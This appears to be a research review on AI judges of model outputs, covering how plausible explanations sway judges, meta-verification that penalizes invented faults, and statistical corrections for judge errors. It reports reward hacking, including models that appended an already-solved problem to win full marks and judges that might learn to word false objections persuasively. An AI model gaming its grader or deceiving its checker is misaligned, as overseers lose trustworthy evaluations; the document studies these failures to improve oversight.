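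The researchers then tested ten ways of showing people the fact-checker's work on the doubtful sentences. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing them only its search results and quoted evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which would mean people with the evidence got about 85% of the doubtful sentences right.

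As people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive kinds of assistance made them worse at it. Evidence also helps only readers who look at it, and according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), earlier studies found that few people inspect the sources behind an AI explanation. Reviewers short of time may not question the verdict. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls this the "rubber-stamp effect" and recommends that people decide what information matters before an AI system looks for it.

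### How explanations move AI judges

AI judges can also accept a wrong answer because a plausible explanation comes with it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* measured this by having 14 judges that can read images assess answers to questions about medical scans, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. In the main set, 96 answers were wrong and 84 were right. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and their explanations, and each judge saw the same answer with and without an explanation.

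Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. Adding an ordinary justification lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Arguments written to persuade, using 41 different techniques, were no more effective, lowering it by 12.5 points. With explanations, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect", and called 23% of them "definitely correct".

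These explanations came with the answers rather than from another judge. A false reason for rejecting an output might push the reader towards rejection instead.

There are two ways an explanation could have caused the drop. It could have made the judges more willing to accept any answer, or it could have made right and wrong answers harder for them to tell apart. Signal detection theory separates the two with a threshold *c* and a measure of discrimination *d′*:

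$$c=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W)+z(R)],\qquad d'=z(W)-z(R)$$

*W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, *R* is the share of right answers it rejects, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily, and a lower *d′* means it is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the effect of an ordinary justification.

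| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% → 27.1% | 60.7% → 23.8% | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% → 10.4% | 19.0% → 4.8% | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 67.7% | 9.5% → 10.7% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 38.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
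| Average of all 14 | 42.4% → 29.7% | 23.3% → 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the change was almost entirely a shift in threshold. It rejected far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones, and it could barely tell them apart to begin with. InternVL3.5-8B became more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, the threshold clearly moved and discrimination didn't clearly change, although the 95% interval for the change in *d′* runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a small loss is possible.

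For someone who acts on the verdicts, a moved threshold mostly changes how many bad outputs get through. On the averages in the table, the judges now accept 70% of wrong answers, up from 58%. Each verdict is about as reliable as before. If half the answers are wrong, the share of rejected answers that are wrong rises from 65% to 70%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 43% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the change.

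A stricter prompt can sometimes move a judge's threshold for accepting answers back up. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0. If a judge has lost some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, changing the threshold would not restore it.

The judges were responding to what the explanations said. Empty text in the style of an explanation made them slightly stricter. An explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter, and they rejected 54.0% of the right answers instead of 23.3%. Persuasive explanations swayed the judges even on easy questions, which they could answer themselves 93% of the time, and cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. However, the researchers ran the commercial judges at their lowest reasoning settings,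 and the judges might resist better at higher ones.

Models don't always follow a false argument. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models wrote court rulings after reading a lawyer's submission that contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. They also had the correct record, though some may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record. Shah and colleagues cite mixed results for other signals, with judges drifting towards earlier scores they can see but often ignoring a wrong reference answer.

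The models in the court study rarely pointed out the error, even though they avoided it. They named and corrected it in 9% of rulings, and in 25% when the prompt told them to. Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 53% and 84%. If a model silently ignores a false reason, the next reader may still believe it.

A model may also read the reason and act on it. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which the writing model revises a rejected text using the judge's reason as its instruction. If the judge correctly rejects the text but names the wrong fault, the writing model may change a part that was fine and leave the real fault in place.

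### Asking for a consequence that someone can check

How well a model detects bad reasons depends heavily on the prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* gave models the same flawed reasoning with different prompts. The models caught 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50%. With the general question, models were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to report an error when there was an omission as when the reasoning was sound. The ratio was about 4 with the list and 1.8 with the targeted prompt. Telling a model exactly what to look for finds more errors but can make each report less informative.

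Arunkumar V compared questions that differ more fundamentally. Three judges read 2,800 explanations from 20 models of why a rule system had denied a request. All were for denials that can have several independent reasons, such as the public housing case in which the family's assets and its home each barred it. The judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall. A program that applies the rules determined whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. The AUROC figures measure how well each rating separates explanations whose named changes could lead to approval from those whose changes couldn't.

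| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, are the reasons correct? | AUROC, would acting on them work? | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges weren't necessarily wrong to approve so many explanations, because most of the reasons were true but incomplete, as in the housing case. But they did badly on the question they were answering, as well as on the one that mattered to the applicant. Their correctness ratings identified explanations that cited a real ground for the denial with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56.

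To answer the second question, a judge has to apply the rules to a changed case, which makes it harder to approve a reason just because it sounds right. A weaker judge may still get this wrong, as Qwen3.8-27B did. The quality rating did nearly as well for the other two judges, partly because it came right after the question about acting on the reasons. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 for quality but stayed at about 0.97 for acting on the reasons.

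Asking what would have to change was useful for checking explanations but not for writing them. When three small models were asked to tell applicants exactly what would have to change, their explanations were hardly more or less likely to be ones that could lead to approval. When the researchers made the changes the models proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. Asking for every rule behind the denial worked better. It raised the share of explanations that could lead to approval by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

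The lesson for AI judges is to turn a stated fault into a prediction that someone can test. These invented examples show how:

| The judge's reason for rejecting an output | What to check |
|---|---|
| "The function fails on an empty list." | Run it on an empty list. |
| "The cited standard is out of date." | Look up whether another had replaced it on the relevant date. |
| "Step 4 of the proof doesn't follow from step 3." | Look for a case where step 3 is true and step 4 is false. |
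| "The answer is unclear." | Ask several readers what it means and see if they agree. |

Someone other than the judge has to carry out the check. When Elasky and colleagues told a Qwen judge to name a failing input, it often made one up, and running the program on that input would have shown this. A check can also be inconclusive. Even if nobody finds a case where step 3 is true and step 4 is false, the inference from step 3 to step 4 may still be wrong.

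A second prediction is that repairing the fault will make the output acceptable. If a programmer fixes the function's handling of empty lists and it then passes a thorough set of tests, the judge had found what was wrong. If the function still fails, the stated reason was true but incomplete, as with the family's assets. The programmer should rely on the tests instead of asking the same judge again, because a judge that tends to look for faults may reject the repaired version for a fault that isn't there.

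## Checking the reasons and training judges on them

A developer who trains a judge usually rewards it for correct verdicts and ignores its reasons, because verdicts take much less work to label. The judge can then earn full reward even when the faults it lists don't exist. One remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the verdict. The developer can include the result of this check in the judge's reward.

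### How a judge earns full reward for invented faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts scored machine-written proofs of competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier read each proof, wrote an analysis listing any faults, and gave its own score. Its reward, provided the response had the right format, was

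$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

where *s* is the expert's score and *s′* is the verifier's.

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it divides by a quantity that can be zero. A verifier that gives the proof 0 receives the full reward even if it misses this error and objects to a valid induction step instead. Reinforcement learning, the training method used here, makes the whole of a well-rewarded response more likely, including the false objection as well as the correct score.

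Rewarding a judge only for its verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, its rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the judge stopped doing it and relied on easier cues.

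In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar but less consistent effect. They measured the share of right verdicts whose reasons didn't match a reference explanation. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge prefers the better reply for its bullet points, while the reference prefers it for its empathy. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of mismatches on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9% for Qwen3-14B, but hardly changed it for the smaller Qwen3-8B (45.8% before and 44.6% after).

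### Meta-verification step by step

To train their meta-verifier, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's analyses and trained a model to predict those scores. The meta-verifier receives the problem, the proof, the verifier's analysis and the scoring rules. It doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. Instead, it checks:

- whether the proof really contains what the analysis attributes to it;
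- whether each reported fault is real and the analysis explains it correctly;
- whether the wording of the analysis is accurate;
- whether the verifier's score fits the faults it found.

The analysis gets 0 if all the reported faults are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, or the analysis reports none, it gets 1, or 0.5 if the wording or the score is wrong. This rating, *R*<sub>meta</sub>, then enters the verifier's reward:

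$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

*R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a right score supported only by invented faults now earns nothing. These invented cases show how the reward works when the format is right:

| Expert's score | Verifier's score | Faults the verifier reports | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Reward |
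|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | One real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | One imaginary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One real, one imaginary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One imaginary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Meta-verification penalizes invented faults but not missed ones. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must pass an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only *R*<sub>score</sub> penalizes the omission, and the penalty is mild for a proof with minor errors. As the last row shows, a verifier that reports no faults gets the same reward as one that gives the right score but reports one real fault and one invented one. This could teach a verifier to leave out faults it isn't sure of.

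With the new reward, the average rating of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Depending on how many of the flawed analyses got 0 and how many got 0.5, these averages mean that between 15% and 30% had something wrong with them before training, and between 4% and 8% after. The share was probably higher among analyses that reported faults, since those that reported none passed the main check automatically. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they show that the verifier learned to get higher ratings from it, not necessarily that it learned to give better reasons.

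Shao and colleagues used the same idea to train a model to write proofs and then grade them. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof could therefore earn 0.24 if the model described its flaws accurately, but nothing if the model claimed it was correct.

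### Whether better reasons bring better verdicts

Shao and colleagues improved the judges' reasons without improving their verdicts. Other researchers have compared judges trained on verdicts alone with judges also rewarded for good reasons, and some found that the second group gave better verdicts too.

Kong and colleagues made this comparison with Intern-S2-Preview-35B. For the reason-aware version, gpt-oss-120b compared each response with the expert's notes and gave partial credit on the same scale as in their benchmark. They tested the judges on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

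| Training | Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | Invalid proofs rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Rewarding good reasons raised the TNR by 4.8 points without lowering the TPR. But if about half of the 94 proofs were invalid, as in the full benchmark, that gain is only about two proofs and could easily be chance. The incentive was also fairly weak, since a correct rejection with poor reasons still earned half the reward. Changing the training data made a larger difference. In a later version of the verifier, adding flawed proofs that models had repaired raised the TPR from 56.8% to 81.4% and lowered the TNR by only 2.8 points.

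Wang and colleagues used a stricter reward, the product of a score for the reasons and a score for the verdict:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

*R*<sub>outcome</sub> is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *R*<sub>rationale</sub> is the average precision, a measure from research on search engines that gives more credit for putting the right items first:

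$$R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k} P@k\cdot I(k)$$

Here |*R*| is the number of expert reasons, *I*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 if it doesn't, and *P*@*k* is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave three reasons, and the judge also gives three, of which two match:

| Judge's matching reasons | Calculation | Score |
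|---|---|---|
| First and second | (1 + 1) / 3 | 0.67 |
| First and third | (1 + 2/3) / 3 | 0.56 |
| Second and third | (1/2 + 2/3) / 3 | 0.39 |

The formula encourages a judge to find the experts' points and put them first, but a false reason lowers the score only if a reason matching one of those points comes after it. A judge could therefore add any number of invented reasons at the end of its list without losing reward, and Wang and colleagues didn't limit the length of the list during training.

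With this reward, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 37%, compared with 21% after verdict-only training and 25% before any training. On creative writing, which different people had annotated, consistency was 25%, compared with 17% after verdict-only training and 24% before any training. So on unfamiliar material, the main benefit of rewarding reasons was preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

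Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only when its verdict was right and its reasons matched the reference. For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, this cut the share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons from 46.9% with verdict-only training to 29.2%.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to this kind of matching because a valid reason may be missing from the reference, and a rationale can resemble the reference while making unsupported claims. Their method scores a rationale without a reference, on three qualities including soundness and coverage. Soundness measures whether the rationale's claims are true and follow from one another, and no claim can score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences between the responses, which a model lists without seeing the rationale or the verdict.

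Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Suppose correctness and style count equally, and the judge has shown that response A is better on correctness by at least half the scale. If the rationale doesn't mention style, B could still be better overall, and the support score is 0.375. If the rationale also shows that the styles are equally good, the score is 0.625. Any score above 0.5 means the verdict holds in every case the rationale leaves open.

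Sun and colleagues then trained judges to prefer the better of two judgments. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs, both verdicts were right and only the quality of the reasons differed. The next table compares verdict accuracy after the two kinds of training. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style, and PPE-Preference is a set of human preferences.

| Study | Judge | Test | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
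|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.3% | 52.0% |
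| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |

The gains range from zero to nine points. They are smallest on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference, where the right verdict is whichever answer people preferred. Better reasoning may not help much there, because preferences are partly a matter of taste. On JudgeBench, one answer is objectively correct, so a judge can gain more from checking details. The comparison in Sun and colleagues' study may not be entirely even, since verdict-only training can't use pairs in which both verdicts are right and may have had less data.

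Training a judge on reasons can be useful even when its verdicts hardly improve, because a failed reason becomes a better sign that the verdict is wrong. Lai and colleagues tested two Qwen3-14B judges on HelpSteer3, one trained on verdicts alone and the other on reasons too. If a checker could find the mismatched reasons without a reference, and wrong verdicts always came with bad reasons, 40% of the first judge's verdicts would pass the check, and 59% of those that failed would still be right. For the second judge, 54% would pass, and only 48% of those that failed would be right. A developer could then rely on more of the second judge's verdicts and would have better grounds for setting the others aside.

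### Who checks the checker

A meta-verifier is also an AI judge and can be wrong. A third model added to check it can be wrong too, so the chain of checks has to end with something more reliable than another model's opinion.

In Kong and colleagues' training runs, the checking ultimately relied on expert notes. With those notes, gpt-oss-120b agreed with experts on 96.7% of analyses, although it had rejected only 38.7% of invalid proofs when judging alone. A model can therefore recognize a fault that an expert has written down, even if it would usually miss that fault on its own.

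Such notes can improve the judge during training, but they aren't available once it is in use, since anyone who had them would already know whether the proof is valid. Checking the judge's reasons at that point requires another method.

Expert notes are also expensive, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference explanations, from the correct verdict or from people's comments, and decide whether each judge's reasons matched them. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the best reasons by this measure. On PPE-Preference, only 1.6% of its correct verdicts had mismatched reasons, compared with 6.9% for the next best model, although its verdicts were less accurate than those of most other models. Its reasons may be very good, but they were also compared with references it had written itself. Lai and colleagues checked its matching decisions against human annotators, which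 helps with matching errors but not with references that favor Gemini's way of reasoning.

A narrower question can make the checker's job easier without notes. Shao and colleagues argue that it is easier to check a reported fault than to find one, since the checker knows where to look. They used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyzes the same proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the fault is real.
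3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives in any analysis, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but don't give the rate of agreement. The procedure has the same gap as the meta-verifier's instructions. If every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof gets a perfect score, and the next version of the verifier learns from that label.

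Repeated checks remove many errors. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had Qwen3-32B check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and took the majority vote. The votes agreed with human labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Judges trained on the votes were slightly better at finding the first wrong step than judges trained on the verdicts of a checker that knew the correct final answer (67.5 against 66.4 on a 100-point scale). Knowing the answer misled that checker, which tended to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. Notes about the actual errors are therefore more useful to a checker than the final answer alone.

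Voting doesn't help with errors that every run makes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra judged each proof eight times. One proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all 24 judgments gave it full marks. A separate jury of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gave it 0.

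That jury made mistakes too. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Nemotron's own verifiers and the jury both gave its six solutions about 32 points out of 42, while the official graders gave them 30. In both cases, the whole difference came from the same two problems. The error is small and comes from a single exam, but it shows that models from different companies can overrate the same proofs.

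Some checks, such as running a program on the input that a judge says breaks it, don't depend on a model's opinion. A proof assistant such as Lean can also check a proof written in its formal language. Judges of images can draw a box around a fault, and *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) compares such boxes with written explanations for use in meta-verification. If the location of the fault is known, a program can measure whether the box covers it, but a person or a model has to read a written explanation to assess it.

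Where no such test exists, experts can review a sample of the checker's decisions and measure what share of bad reasons it catches and what share of good ones it faults. The checker can be imperfect, because we can use those two rates in the earlier formula for unreliable checkers to work out how far to trust it.

### Better reasons or more convincing ones

A judge trained to satisfy a meta-verifier might learn to find real faults, or to describe imaginary ones in a way that the meta-verifier accepts. Rahman and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation when they used their judges to train models to solve mathematics problems. Some models learned to end their answer with an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. Strict rules about answer format stopped this. Those models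 were solving problems rather than judging, but a judge in training has the same incentive to exploit its meta-verifier's mistakes.

The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 in Shao and colleagues' study doesn't show which of these happened, because the verifier was rewarded for the approval of the same meta-verifier that produced the ratings. The verifier is unlikely to have simply stopped reporting faults, since it would then have given too many flawed proofs a perfect score, and the accuracy of its scores stayed stable. But it could have learned to report one safe fault per proof and leave out the rest, or to word its objections more persuasively.

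Wang and colleagues have better evidence because they used one model, Qwen3-Turbo, to match the reasons during training and another, DeepSeek-R1, in the final test, so the improvement on HelpSteer3 can't come only from tricks that work on Qwen3-Turbo. But the trained judge's rationale consistency was 12 points higher than the untrained judge's on HelpSteer3 and only 1.4 points higher on creative writing. The judge probably learned, in part, which points HelpSteer3's annotators tend to raise.

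After this training, 98.7% of the judge's reasons cited concrete evidence, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. But a specific reason can still be false. DeepSeek-R1 looked for seven kinds of flaw, including vague claims, uncheckable claims and contradictions, but not plain factual errors, so a judge could invent a precise detail and still pass all seven checks.

Expert notes give a checker some protection against persuasion, because an invented fault won't match them however well the judge describes it. Without notes, the checker has to decide whether the fault is real, and a fluent explanation may sway it.

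The strongest sign of real improvement is the rise in Wang and colleagues' JudgeBench results, because those tests score only the verdict and persuasive wording can't raise the score. Qwen3-14B rose nine points, or about 32 more correct verdicts out of 350. These gains still don't show that any particular reason is true.

To check whether the training improved the judge, experts could review judgments from before and after it without knowing which are which. They would rate each judgment and count the real faults it reports, the imaginary ones and the real ones it misses. If the judge has improved, it should report fewer imaginary faults without missing more real ones. If the meta-verifier's ratings rise much more than the experts' ratings do, the judge has learned to get higher ratings from the meta-verifier without a matching improvement in its judgments.

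For example, suppose a judge invents the fault in 20% of its rejections. The checker catches 90% of these inventions and never flags a good reason, so it flags 18% of the rejections. After training, it flags only 8%. The judge may now invent faults in about 9% of its rejections, with the checker still catching 90% of them. Or the judge may still invent faults in 20%, with the checker now catching only 40% of them. Among the rejections the checker passes, about 1% contain an invented fault in the first case and 13% in the second, so experts could tell the two cases apart by reading a few hundred of these rejections.

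## What each use of a verdict can tolerate

How much harm a wrong reason does depends on what people do with the verdict. Suppose a judge correctly rejects a student's proof but names an error that isn't there. The student may spend an afternoon looking for it. A researcher who only wants to know what share of 1,000 proofs are valid is unaffected, because the rejection was right.

### Averages over many outputs

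An average can be close to correct despite many wrong verdicts because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether the items models recommended were in a catalog. It made 24 mistakes on the human-labeled examples, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but its overall rate was only 4 percentage points off.

A developer who knows the judge's TPR and TNR can correct for the mistakes that don't cancel. Let *p* be the true share of good outputs and *q* the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share TPR of the good outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so

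$$q=p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{q+\mathrm{TNR}-1}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose GPT-5.5 accepts half of a large set of proofs, with the error rates that Kong and colleagues measured, a TPR of 78.9% and a TNR of 73.3%. Then

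$$p=\frac{0.50+0.733-1}{0.789+0.733-1}=\frac{0.233}{0.522}\approx 0.45$$

so about 45% of the proofs are valid. Claude Opus 4.8, which lets most invalid proofs through, would accept about 77% of the same set, and the formula with its own rates would again give 45%. The judges' reasons appear nowhere in this calculation. GPT-5.5 could name the wrong error every time it rejected an invalid proof, and the estimate would be just as good.

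*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without the correction, verdicts overstate the scores of weak models and understate those of strong ones, so models look more alike than they are. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, a model whose proofs are valid 10% of the time would appear to score 32%, and one whose proofs are valid 90% of the time would appear to score 74%.

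The correction needs more human labels than one might expect. Suppose experts label 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs to measure the judge's rates. By Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, the 95% interval around the 45% would extend about 11 points either way for GPT-5.5 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.8, however many unlabeled proofs the judge read. If the experts instead labeled 200 random proofs from the set, without using the judge, the interval would extend only about 7 points. So this correction saves work mainly when a developer can measure the judge once and reuse its rates for other models. Very small samples can produce impossible results. In the catalog study, one catalog had only three labeled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

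Reusing the rates is risky, though, because a judge can be better at assessing one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
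|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ is a newer method that starts from the human labels and refines them with the judge's verdicts. It was the only method that put Gemma ahead, although it exaggerated the lead. The shared correction was worse than no correction. The formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value of 0 would mean that the judge was guessing, and the smaller the value, the more the formula magnifies any mismatch in the rates. On mathematics questions the judge did better and its rates for the two models were closer, but the shared correction still turned a true lead of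 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models. Some researchers at least disclose that they have not checked for such differences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether remarks by different reviewers of a paper were similar. The researchers measured its error rates only on pairs that involved an AI review, but also applied them to pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

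When verdicts are averaged, wrong reasons matter mainly as a warning that the judge's rates may not carry over to other models. For example, the Qwen judge that objected to old internet standards regardless of the date would have a lower TPR for a model that often cites old documents correctly than for one that cites new ones. Reading some of a judge's reasons for each model can reveal a problem like this before anyone collects new labels, but the labels are needed to measure it.

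### Decisions about a single output

When the deciding reason for a rejection turns out to be wrong, someone should recheck the verdict. In the earlier example, GPT-5.5's rejections of this kind were right only 46% of the time. The first step is to discard the false faults and check whether any remaining fault is real and serious enough to justify the rejection. If none is, the output needs a new judgment.

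*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for solving olympiad problems that includes a similar recheck. A verifier lists the faults in a solution and separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. An optional step reviews each fault and deletes those that aren't real. The solver then revises the solution and the verifier checks it again. The system accepts a solution only after it passes five checks in a row. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%.

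The paper doesn't isolate the effect of reviewing the faults. But the design's obvious advantage is that a wrongly reported fault leads to another round of work instead of getting the solution rejected. If the solver disputes a complaint, it can explain the step more clearly.

When nobody can recheck a rejection, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If 46% of rejections are correct, it is better to keep the rejection when accepting a bad output would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A security team would keep the rejected code out, while a teacher might reasonably accept a student's work despite the rejection.

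### Repeating the judgment

Asking the same judge again is the easiest way to recheck a verdict, but it adds less than it seems to. Kong and colleagues ran their trained verifier eight times on each of 94 proofs and accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. The last column shows what eight independent runs would have produced.

| | One run | Eight runs, all must accept | Eight independent runs |
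|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted (TPR) | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs rejected (TNR) | 77.0% | 85.0% | over 99.9% |

If the eight runs were independent, a valid proof would pass all of them only 19% of the time (0.814<sup>8</sup>), and an invalid proof would do so less than once in 100,000 times. The real runs mostly repeated one another, so eight of them had about the same effect as 1.1 to 1.3 independent runs, whether measured by the share of valid proofs that passed or the share of invalid ones.

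This overlap protected valid proofs, since few of them were rejected over a stray objection. It also meant that seven extra runs caught only about a third of the invalid proofs that a single run missed. Huang and Yang were more optimistic about their own verifier, writing that a few more runs would very likely catch a critical error it had missed, but they based this on their experience using it and didn't measure it. Kong and colleagues' proofs should, if anything, have made repetition more useful, because the researchers had kept proofs on which the untrained version of the same model gave different verdicts on different runs.

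Repeating a judgment also leaves the judge's biases in place, such as the preference for one position described earlier. Norman and colleagues suggest that a developer who measures a reliability above 0.95 should also check that each position gets between 40% and 60% of the wins.

### Panels of different models

Different models should share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of one model, but they still share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

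$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose members made independent mistakes, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

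Mikhailov and colleagues found much the same when judges compared chatbot responses. Their five best judges were wrong on 38% of comparisons, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons. On a 100-point scale of agreement with people, a majority vote of the five scored 48.9, while the best judge alone scored 49.4. Adding weaker judges to the vote lowered its score further.

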